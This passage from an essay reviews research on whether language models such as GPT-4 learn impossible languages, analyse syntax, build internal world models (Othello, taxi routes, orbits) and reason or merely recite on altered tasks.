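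Chomsky and colleagues stated as fact that language models have no such limit. The evidence was thin. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, found that Chomsky and others who made the claim had cited only one experiment, on an older type of network. They ran their own. They took a collection of English text, altered every sentence by a fixed recipe to make a dozen impossible languages, and trained GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, from scratch five times on each. They then measured perplexity on 10,000 new sentences. For a text of n tokens,

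perplexity = exp(L / n),

where L is the training quantity defined earlier. A perplexity of 20 means that the network is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The models did worst on English with the words of each sentence in random order. They did better when all sentences of the same length had the same scrambled order, and better still when the scrambling stayed within windows of ten, five or three tokens. They did best on ordinary English throughout training, but the gap between ordinary English and reversed sentences was much smaller.

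Kallini and colleagues also built languages with a counting rule, which puts the marker for a singular or plural verb four words or four tokens after the verb, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". The differences in perplexity between these languages and one with the marker directly after the verb were "quite minimal". In a test of the marker alone, GPT-2 learned to predict it in the right place even under the counting rules, which children supposedly cannot learn, though it did so less confidently than when the marker directly followed the verb.

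These results don't all count equally against Chomsky. Random scrambling destroys information, so any learner would do badly on it. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes this objection and argues that the languages the models learned less well were simply more complex or more random. The fixed scrambles are a fairer test. Each scrambled sentence corresponds to exactly one English sentence, so a perfect predictor would be equally uncertain about both languages overall. Any difference in performance between them must therefore come from the learner. Kallini and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 learns languages more easily when words that help predict each other are close together, as they usually are in real languages.

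Hunter makes a good objection to the counting experiment. The counting rule moves the marker away from the verb, while the comparison language leaves it next to the verb, so the models may have had trouble with the distance rather than the counting. Hunter proposed comparing two languages that both move the marker. One would count words, and the other would use phrase structure to place the marker after the verb's object ("He clean the bookshelf S with glee"). He concluded that without this comparison, the experiment leaves Chomsky's question "untouched".

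Two larger replications did not make that comparison either, and their results conflict. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), Yang, Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences so that the content matched. In 11 of them, the real language had lower perplexity than all its scrambled and reversed variants at every stage of training. In Italian, a variant that swapped neighboring words had slightly lower perplexity than the real language, but the difference was not significant. However, Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English scrambled in windows of three, so perplexity cannot separate real languages from impossible ones in general.

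Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, compared nine languages with six altered versions of each. The models learned the real language more easily in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). The researchers had split text into tokens differently, used more text and changed the training schedule. They acknowledged that such choices could reverse the pattern, but argued that a sound measure of how easily a model learns should not be so fragile. That is fair, but it is a reason to distrust the measure as a whole, including when the results favor Chomsky. Counting wins also ignores the size of the differences. One alteration only swapped the first and third tokens of each sentence, which hardly makes a new language, yet it counted as much as scrambling the whole sentence.

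The evidence about people is also less clear-cut than the theory. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers tried to teach an invented language called Epun to Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages. Neither he nor the comparison groups could learn the Epun rules that ignored sentence structure. But *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply by two of Kallini's co-authors, cites a 2003 study in which volunteers learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and as quickly as real Italian. Defenders of universal grammar look for the difference in brain activity. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) cites evidence that the brain's language networks become less active when people process impossible structures. If people can learn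 such rules as a puzzle, a model's ability to learn them does not by itself show that it differs from people.

"With equal facility" was therefore too strong. The claim is false for GPT-2 on heavily scrambled English and unsettled for the counting rules, which matter most to Chomsky's theory. All three sets of experiments used GPT-2, so they provide little evidence about GPT-4.

### What a child does with less text

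In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, a manuscript circulated in 2023, Piantadosi argued that the success of language models "undermines virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language". Generative linguists, who work in Chomsky's tradition, had long argued that what children hear is too sparse and messy to teach them grammar unless they already have much of it built in. Language models have no built-in grammar, yet they produce grammatical text. Piantadosi also argued that the models are themselves genuine theories of language, with representations of syntax and meaning. In the abstract of the version published in July 2024, he wrote a little more mildly that the models "undermine strong claims" for innateness.

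The linguists' main answer was that people acquire language from several orders of magnitude less data than large language models do. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) made this point in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* and called children's success with so little data the central mystery of the field. A model trained on vastly more language than any child could hear has not solved that mystery, and shows at most that a learner with enough text doesn't need an innate grammar.

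That answer is right about GPT-4 but does not refute Piantadosi's argument, because researchers can train models on less data. Yang and colleagues used about ten million words of English, which they equate to what a child hears in the first two to five years, and their models still generally did better on real languages, as measured by perplexity. Achieving low perplexity is far less than talking like a five-year-old, but experimenters can now vary the gap in data between models and children. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, partly supports Piantadosi from inside the field. He calls Piantadosi's dismissal of Chomsky "ruthless", adds that generative linguists deserve it, and accepts that there is evidence against the claim that children's input is too poor to learn language from.

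Kallini's co-authors take a middle position in their 2026 reply. They hold that language models count against the view that innate biases have to be rigid and specific to language, but not against innate biases in general. A preference for keeping related words close together, for example, might help with many tasks besides grammar. This middle position seems to be the most that the evidence supports.

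The debate over innate grammar doesn't settle whether ChatGPT was intelligent. When Chomsky's essay came out, Bender, who shared his low opinion of the technology, called that debate "just completely beside the point here".

### The stubborn sentence and explicit grammar

"John is too stubborn to talk to" means that John is so stubborn that nobody can talk to him. Chomsky and colleagues wrote that a program "may well" take it to mean that John is so stubborn that he won't talk to anyone. It might reason by analogy from "John ate an apple" and "John ate", where the shorter sentence does mean that John ate something or other. They reported no test of this. On the day the essay was published, a MetaFilter reader tried the sentence on ChatGPT and posted the result in the thread *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023). ChatGPT answered that John was unwilling to listen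 to others or change his opinions, which is the right reading. This one answer proves little, because ChatGPT's answers vary from day to day and its training text may well have discussed the sentence, which is a stock example in Chomsky's linguistics.

Chomsky and colleagues used the example to argue more broadly that such programs cannot *explain* the rules of syntax and that correct explanations "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data". Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023) tested this claim in *Large linguistic models*, a paper they revised heavily in 2025. They asked models to draw the structure of sentences and work out the rules of unfamiliar languages, as linguistics students do. They wrote 120 new problems so that no model could have memorized the answers. Three graduate students in linguistics marked the results, and an answer counted as correct if at least two accepted it.

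The revised paper compares four models, including the GPT-4 of March 2023 and o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in late 2024.

| Task (30 problems each) | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw both structures of an ambiguous sentence | 33% or less | 63% |
| Draw a sentence with phrases nested inside similar phrases | about 36% | 87% |
| Show where a displaced word came from | 20% | 93% |
| State where a sound rule applies in an invented language | under 14% | 63% |

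One ambiguous sentence, "Eliza wanted her cast out", can mean that Eliza wanted to be rid of a plaster cast or that she wanted some woman expelled. All the models labeled the sentence ambiguous, but only o1 produced two structures that matched the two meanings. GPT-4's diagrams were too confused to interpret. o1 also solved 28 of the 30 problems about displaced words, which included a construction closely related to the "stubborn" sentence.

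GPT-4's performance largely supports what Chomsky and colleagues said about explaining syntax, because it could often name a feature of a sentence but could not analyse it. However, Dąbkowski and Beguš (2023), in *Large language models and (non-)linguistic recursion*, cited the original version of the same study as showing that GPT-4 was the first model able to analyse language. By 2025, Beguš and colleagues had corrected this premature claim, identifying o1 as the first such model and grouping GPT-4 with the models that could not analyse language reliably.

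But o1's scores count against the "cannot". A defender could stress the word "just", because o1 was trained with reinforcement learning on worked problems as well as on a great deal of text. That would defend the sentence about big data but not the wider argument, which was about machine learning and so includes reinforcement learning. Beguš and colleagues speculate that o1's lead comes from the long reasoning it writes before it answers. They contrast this with a claim by Katzir (2023), a linguist at Tel Aviv University who had replied to Piantadosi, that extra time and resources "are of no use to ChatGPT". That may have been true of ChatGPT in 2023, but it stopped being true of language models within about a year.

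### "Always superficial and dubious"

In *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, Marcus argued that most of the essay's critics had missed the point. He went through four attacks on it and sided with Chomsky each time, but he also found the essay overwritten, needlessly inflammatory, and too reliant on anecdotes, with too little engagement with the experimental literature. He defended its overall conclusion that these systems were useful but a long way from true AI, and even further from telling us anything about the human mind.

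Marcus's best argument came in an exchange with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. ChatGPT had said that the rear left side of a cat has four legs. Hinton replied that a young man with a learning disability had given him the same answer, and asked whether one misunderstanding shows that someone never understands anything. Marcus answered that correct behavior doesn't show understanding either, since a broken clock is right twice a day. Minerva, a language model trained for mathematics, could do two-digit arithmetic but failed completely at four-digit multiplication, which suggested to Marcus that it was matching stored examples. Hinton and Marcus were both right about the limits of single examples. Marcus proposed looking at errors and at how well a system handles cases unlike those it has seen.

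Chomsky's own defense was harder to test. In an email that Marcus published, Chomsky wrote that any improvement in the models' language "only reveals more clearly" their flaws, because they will get better at impossible languages too. On that view, no improvement could count in a model's favor. But the argument works only if models that get better at real languages also get better at impossible ones, and the experiments with GPT-2 give no reason to be sure that they do.

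The essay's remaining evidence was a conversation about ethics. Watumull had asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable. Its answer summarized both sides and included a disclaimer that, as an AI, it had no perspective of its own. Chomsky and colleagues called this "moral indifference born of unintelligence". But they had just written that ChatGPT's programmers had restricted what it could say on controversial subjects. Because OpenAI trained ChatGPT not to take sides, its refusal is poor evidence of what it could otherwise do.

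The invented languages are a better test of the forecast, because solving them requires an explanation in the essay's sense. Each problem consisted of 40 made-up words that followed a hidden rule of pronunciation. In one language, sounds such as f, s and z became long between two vowels. A correct statement of that rule covers both what can occur in the language and what cannot, such as a short s between vowels. GPT-4 identified the lengthening but placed it before unstressed vowels, although nothing in the data indicated stress. That answer can fairly be called "superficial and dubious". o1 stated the rule correctly. It also correctly identified where each language's rule applied in 19 of the 30 languages, including some with rules that are rare or unnatural in human speech.

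Nineteen out of 30 is far from mastery, but Chomsky and colleagues had written "always", and a program that could find any of these rules was doing something they had said such programs could not do. In Quanta Magazine's *In a First, AI Models Analyze Language* (2025), David Mortensen, a computational linguist at Carnegie Mellon University who had no part in the study, said it looked like "an invalidation" of the claim that language models are not really doing language. The same article supports Marcus on a narrower point, reporting that as of October 2025 no model had taught linguists anything new about language.

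## Whether GPT-4-class systems have a world model

The arguments about meaning and explanation both led to a question about what happens inside a language model. Marcus had given an answer before GPT-4 came out. In December 2022, Marcus, in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, made an argument with four steps:

1. GPT-4 would have essentially the same architecture as GPT-3, as rumors suggested.
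2. Systems built that way suffer from "an inability to construct internal models of how the world works".
3. Without such models, a system cannot understand things at an abstract level.
4. GPT-4 would therefore still not understand the world, and its mistakes would eventually show this.

He thought that AI people could trust would need a new architecture, with explicit knowledge and world models at its core.

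He mostly cited errors as evidence for the second step. One ChatGPT answer, for instance, was that churros were good for surgery because their compact size allows greater precision. Someone impressed by GPT-4 could argue the opposite, that its good answers showed it had a good internal model. Experiments have since shown that neither inference is reliable.

### Three meanings of "world model"

People in this dispute used "world model" in at least three senses. In the behavioral sense, a system has a world model if it responds correctly in situations unlike those in its training data.

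"World model" can also mean an internal *representation*, a pattern in the network that tracks the state of the world. Changing this pattern changes the output. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) summarizes earlier researchers' definition as "a representation or a mapping of a world, ideally a homomorphism". A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves structure, so if a move turns board position A into position B, the same move should turn the network's representation of A into its representation of B.

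LeCun means something more demanding, a *simulator*. In a talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he called for systems that learn "mental models of how the world works" from sensory input, and that can plan actions to reach a goal. One can write a simulator as a function

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ),

which takes the present state s and a possible action a and returns the next state. A system with a simulator can try out several courses of action in f before it does anything, and then choose the one that ends closest to its goal.

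A system can have one of these and lack the others. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no representation of the board. Conversely, a driver with a perfect map will take wrong turns if she is mistaken about where she is, and an atlas represents where cities are without simulating anything.

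### LeCun's object on a table

LeCun's best-known argument against learning from text relies on a physical example he gave in an interview in January 2022. Everyone knows that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will move too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, and concluded that a language model would never learn it, however large it was.

LeCun was wrong about the example, since GPT-4 answers the question easily, and the stacking puzzle required harder knowledge of the same kind. GPT-4 had little knowledge of events after September 2021, so it probably did not get the answer from people discussing his interview. He mistakenly expected that text would have to explain the fact for a model to learn it. Stories about trains, waiters and moving house contain many sentences that make sense only if things resting on a moving surface move with it, and next-token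 prediction rewards a network for learning this pattern.

LeCun later made a more general argument based on how much data people take in. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimates that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second, so a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes. That is fifty times as much as the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text he compares it with, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. LeCun concludes that most of our knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world.

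That may be true of people, but a count of bytes doesn't show what a learner can get from text. Much of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment before, whereas writers tend to record what they think is worth telling. Still, the comparison makes it plausible that text leaves out much physical detail, such as exactly how a cup slides and tips when someone jerks the table. A correct sentence about the cup is evidence about a system's behavior in one case, but it isn't evidence that the system has a simulator that could predict the cup's path.

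### How researchers find and test a representation

A small network that plays the board game Othello provides the clearest evidence against Marcus's second step. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. Discs can change color repeatedly, so working out what the board looks like from a list of moves requires replaying the game.

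Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network's only task was to predict the next one. It was given neither the rules nor the fact that the squares form a grid. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before. To test whether it had memorized games, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of them, and trained a new copy. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

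So far this is evidence about behavior. To look for a representation, Li and colleagues used a *probe*, a small second network that reads information from the first. Each of Othello-GPT's eight layers turns the moves so far into a list of 512 numbers, called activations. For one square of the board, the probe computes

p = softmax(W₁ · ReLU(W₂ · x)),

where x is the list of activations and p gives the probabilities that the square is empty, black or white. W₁ and W₂ are tables of numbers that the researchers adjust until the probe's answers match the true board. (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.) They trained the probes on 80% of the positions and tested them on the rest.

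The best probes misclassified 1.7% of squares. A flexible enough probe might compute the board itself, so Li and colleagues also trained probes on an untrained Othello-GPT, and those misclassified about 26%. Training had therefore put information about the board into the network's activations.

But a network can contain information that it never uses. The next step was an *intervention*, in which the researchers changed the representation and watched the output. They chose a square, for example one with a white disc, and edited the activations until the probe read it as black:

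x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x.

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want, and α sets the size of the change. The calculation is the same kind used to train a network, but it changes the activations for a single position and leaves the network's parameters alone. Li and colleagues repeated the edit over several layers, because later layers otherwise partly restored the original board, and then let the network finish its prediction.

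If the network used its representation of the board, its predicted moves should now be the legal moves on the edited board, and they almost always were. In 1,000 test positions, the predictions differed from the new set of legal moves by an average of 2.68 moves before the edit and 0.12 after it. In another 1,000 cases, the edit produced a board that no legal game can reach, so memory of earlier games can't explain why the average error fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

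Simpler probes, which only add up weighted activations, had misread more than 20% of squares. Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network used a simple form, recording whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These labels swap every turn. The simple probes had failed because they were trained to detect "black" and "white", so a failed probe is weak evidence that a representation is missing.

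Othello-GPT is a transformer, like the GPT models, and it learned only by next-token prediction. Marcus's second step is therefore false as a claim about what the architecture can do. It could still be true of what language models learn in practice, because Othello is an unusually easy world to model. It has 64 squares and fixed rules, and the list of moves is a complete record of the game.

### Places, states and rhymes in language models

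Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied Llama-2, a family of ordinary language models from Meta. They ran tens of thousands of names through the models, recorded the activations at the end of each name, and trained linear probes on those activations to predict latitude and longitude or a date. They scored the probes on names not used to train them, using R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

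For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.36 for places in New York City. It was 0.84 for the year in which a historical figure died and 0.75 for the date of a news headline. The bigger models did better, and more complicated probes barely improved the results.

The model might store only which country a place is in, while the probe learns where the countries are. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by removing a whole country from the probe's training data and then having it locate places there. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, so random guessing would score 0.5. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They called this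 weak evidence that the model itself represents location, and acknowledged that it did not fully rule out the possibility that the model stores only the country.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons whose activity follows location or date, and reported that basic interventions on these neurons suggest the model uses the information. They wrote that the model's representations of space and time are not "a dynamic causal world model" but basic ingredients of one. In the terms used here, Llama-2 has something like an atlas and a timeline. That is more than Bender and her co-authors allowed in 2021, when they wrote that language models' text is not grounded in any model of the world, and much less than LeCun wants.

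*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how representations combine to produce an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron usually serves many unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable concept. They then traced how these features influenced one another as the model produced a particular word, and tested the resulting diagram by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

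In one case, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The diagram showed such a shortcut, but also a two-step route, in which "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the answer depended partly on an intermediate fact that was not in the text.

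The team also asked for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, the researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and activated "green" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led up to "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line on the inserted word 70% of the time.

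Critics who called GPT-4 "just autocomplete" often meant that it chose each word without planning ahead. That description is wrong for at least some of the behavior of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which belongs to the same class of systems. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. However, they say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to report.

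The arithmetic results fit neither side's view well. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the sum and, in parallel, looked up the last digit from a stored fact about numbers ending in 6 and 9. Asked how it got 95, it described carrying the one, which was not how it had done the calculation. But the model also used the stored fact outside explicit sums. The same feature was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, wherever the model had to add a 6 and a 9 to predict what came next.

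### Good directions from an incoherent map

The strongest evidence for the skeptics comes from a 2024 study by Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher, and his co-authors. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, based on records of real taxi rides. Each route gave a starting point and a destination, followed by a series of turns such as "north" or "southeast". The data covered 4,580 intersections, and the transformers never saw a map.

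They trained a separate network on each of three kinds of route: shortest, shortest with varying traffic, and random. All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and probes could identify the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

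Vafa and colleagues then applied a stricter test. If two routes end at the same corner and have the same destination, any legal continuation of one is also legal for the other. A network with a coherent map should therefore treat the two routes alike, and the researchers called its score on this test "compression." They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the turn a network had chosen with a random legal one.

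| Training routes | Compression (1 is perfect) | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 10% of turns replaced | Valid trips, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Finally, they reconstructed the street map that each network's routes implied. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible directions. Occasional errors could not explain this, because routes from the true map with random errors added at the same rate produced a much cleaner map. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the city's street map.

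Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on random routes and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could correctly identify at least 90% of the taxi's visits. They also edited the network's representation of the taxi's position, moving it from one corner next to the destination to another. The network then gave the correct turn for the new corner in 93% of cases, compared with none before the edit and 8% after edits towards random corners.

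The wrong turns happened mainly because the network lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can override it and cause a turn that would be legal only there. The signal was weakest late in long trips when the taxi was still far from its destination. Such cases made up 0.1% of positions in training and 5.4% in a test like the one used to produce Vafa and colleagues' map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of successful trips in a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

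This is a direct counterexample to Marcus's inference that a system that makes mistakes lacks a world model, but it applies to only one of the three networks. In the two networks trained on shortest routes, with and without traffic, only 13% and 17% of intersections met the 90% standard, so Vafa and colleagues' verdict on those two holds. The third network had a good map but was still unreliable, which would matter to a passenger.

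The kind of training data seems to matter a great deal. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly and one trained on championship games failed immediately. Random data include unusual situations that purposeful human behavior mostly leaves out. Human writing is arguably closer to the championship games, which is a reason to expect a language model's world model to be patchy, with good coverage of what people often write about and poor coverage elsewhere.

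### Predicting orbits without gravity

A second study went further and asked whether accurate prediction leads a network to the laws behind the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took their example from the history of astronomy. Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Newton explained the ellipses with a force,

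F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with orbits.

The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it a little further on a small number of true forces and had it predict the rest. They reasoned that a model's predictions from a few examples reveal the assumptions already built into it, so a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should learn to predict forces quickly.

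The model's force predictions were poor. A program searched for the formula that best matched them and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which ignores distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues gave a smaller version of the test to three reasoning models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt listed 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the other values. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to guess what the numbers represented as well as calculate the missing ones. All three had surely seen Newton's law many times in training, so the result suggests that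 they did not recognize when to apply it, rather than that they had not learned it.

The same study found that networks trained on Othello games had partial knowledge of the board. When the researchers trained them to reconstruct the current board, the reconstructions often had wrong squares but still allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real board. The networks had kept as much of the board as they needed to predict the next move. This is consistent with the earlier probes, whose error rate of 1.7% per square amounts to about one wrong square per board. What the networks had learned also helped with other tasks. A transformer already trained on games learned to judge which color had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

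*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed. One cause was how Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens. They had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were adjacent. Even after training, its internal representation of a circular orbit was four blurred clouds. Because the network couldn't measure distance well, it had little chance of finding the law of gravity, which depends on distance.

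Liu and colleagues therefore fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. The results depended on how many earlier positions the network was given. With 100, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, probes recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an R² for force of about 0.999. Liu and colleagues call the first a Keplerian world model and the second a Newtonian one. They used only probes, so unlike the Othello and taxi experiments, their work did not show that editing the representation changes the output.

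The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions. Nothing in its training favored Newton's law, because an ellipse predicts an orbit at least as well. The network therefore had a world model, but one that captured the orbit's shape rather than the forces the physicists wanted. The result also gives Marcus some support. He had predicted that trustworthy AI would need more built-in structure, and the network learned forces only after people who already knew Newtonian mechanics restricted its input.

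### What is known about GPT-4 itself

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small networks trained on a single task, or from language models other than GPT-4. OpenAI kept GPT-4's parameters private, so outside researchers could not probe or edit its activations. Llama-2's maps became more accurate as the models got larger, so GPT-4 likely had maps at least as good, but this is an inference from other models.

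The 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues includes a rare direct test of GPT-4's behavior. It used puzzles about three people in three seats, with clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 was right every time when the clues settled who sat where. The researchers then paired different clue lists that left the same arrangements possible, so any further statement should be acceptable after both lists or after neither. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 out of 1 for treating the pairs alike, lower than GPT-3.5's 0.33, although GPT-3.5 had solved fewer of the puzzles. GPT-4 evidently solved them without keeping consistent track of the possibilities. It is unclear whether it lacked the right representation or failed to use it, since the taxi network did badly on a similar measure despite holding an accurate map.

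Marcus also predicted that GPT-4 would lack "reliable models of the things that it talks about" that outside programmers could use, and this is the skeptical claim that holds up best. It fits the results from the seating puzzles and the taxi routes because it is limited to reliability. The broader claim that such systems cannot build internal models at all is false.

LeCun's claim also still holds in part. Text can teach a model what happens to an object on a pushed table, but none of these studies found a learned simulator of the physical world that a language model uses to choose its actions. The closest result is the planned rhymes, but there Claude 3.5 Haiku was planning its own next line. The taxi network had an accurate map, yet it did not appear to find its way by trying out routes. Beckmann and colleagues found that it used a signal for the direction of the destination, somewhat like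 a compass, which favored whichever legal turns led that way. Fixing the signal to north made the taxi drive north.

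## Whether GPT-4 reasoned or recalled

Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that GPT-4 owed its exam scores to having seen many similar questions. If so, it should do much worse when someone alters a familiar problem but leaves the required reasoning the same. Outside researchers could not look inside GPT-4, but from 2023 on, several groups ran tests of this kind, and some repeated them when reasoning models appeared.

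### What an altered problem can show

Addition is the clearest example. To add 35 and 47 in base 10, we start from the right. Five and seven make twelve, which is one ten and two units, so we write 2 and carry 1. Three, four and the carried 1 make eight, so the answer is 82.

In base 9, the columns stand for units and nines, and no digit is higher than 8. Five and seven still make twelve, but twelve is now one nine and three units, so we write 3 and carry 1. The next column again adds up to eight, so the answer is 83. The procedure is the same except that we carry at nine instead of ten. A system that has learned the procedure should get both sums right, while one that has mostly stored base-10 sums will get the base-10 sum right but tend to answer 82 in base 9 too.

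Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting*, turned this idea into a general method. They wrote a task as a function

f_w : X → Y,

where X is the set of possible questions, Y is the set of answers and w stands for the conditions that apply, such as the number base. They kept f the same, changed w from the usual conditions to unusual ones, and compared accuracy. If both versions are equally hard, the drop shows how far the system's skill depends on the usual conditions.

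Wu and colleagues admitted that they could not always make the altered task exactly as hard as the original. Sums in base 9, for example, have slightly more digits on average. A system might also fail because it has not understood the new conditions. To check for this, they asked an easier question that depends on the same conditions, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). A good score on the altered version doesn't prove that the system reasoned either, because the training text may include some base-9 arithmetic.

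### The same task under unusual conditions

Wu and colleagues tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 11 tasks. The table shows some of the scores it got when they told it to think step by step.

| Task | What changed | Usual version | Altered version | Check that it understood the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Work out what a Python program does | Lists start at 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
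| Say whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | One rule reversed | 100% | 61% | 96% |
| Place objects using compass directions | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98% | 9% | 100% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

GPT-4 mostly understood what had changed, but its scores still fell a long way. The chess result is especially bad because half of the openings were legal, so guessing would have scored 50%.

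The addition scores also depended on how common each base is. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, both of which programmers use. It scored 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11, which are closer to ten but rarely used. This pattern would be expected if much of the skill comes from training on similar text.

However, recall cannot explain everything. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, GPT-4's score on base-9 addition rose from 39% to 88%. There are more than 5,000 possible sums of two-digit numbers in base 9, so 16 examples could not have supplied the answers. GPT-4 must have had something close to the general procedure and needed help to apply it. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum", a milder conclusion than many readers took from the paper's title.

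"Reasoning or Reciting?" includes a task that bears directly on the unicorn GPT-4 drew for Bubeck. The paper asked GPT-4 to write code that drew various objects upside down or on their side, without using the commands that rotate a finished picture. GPT-4 could put a test line in the right place, but it drew a house and a penguin without turning them as instructed, and it struggled to produce a meaningful unicorn at all. This hardly proves that GPT-4 had no idea what a unicorn is, since most people would also draw a worse unicorn upside down than upright. But it does suggest that the original drawing depended on some familiar way of laying out an animal.

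Logic with false premises produced the smallest drop in the table, but later tests found larger drops on some forms of argument. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) compared how language models handled arguments that agree with common knowledge and arguments that contradict it. The models did almost equally well on both when the form was simple, such as "if A then B; A; therefore B". The gap exceeded 30 percentage points on two forms that involve negation, including "A or B; not A; therefore B". Longer chains of reasoning did not widen the gap much.

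### Answers that are unlikely as text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the training task to work out where a next-word predictor should fail. They predicted that GPT-4 would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, and better when the right answer was probable text, even if probability had nothing to do with the question.

The second prediction is the more surprising one, and they explained it with Bayes' rule:

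P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output).

Suppose the input is a coded message and the output is the decoded sentence. Only one sentence fits the code, so the first factor on the right should determine the answer. But a network that applies the code imperfectly gives several sentences some chance of being right. The second factor, how likely each sentence is in general, then makes the network favor whichever one sounds most normal.

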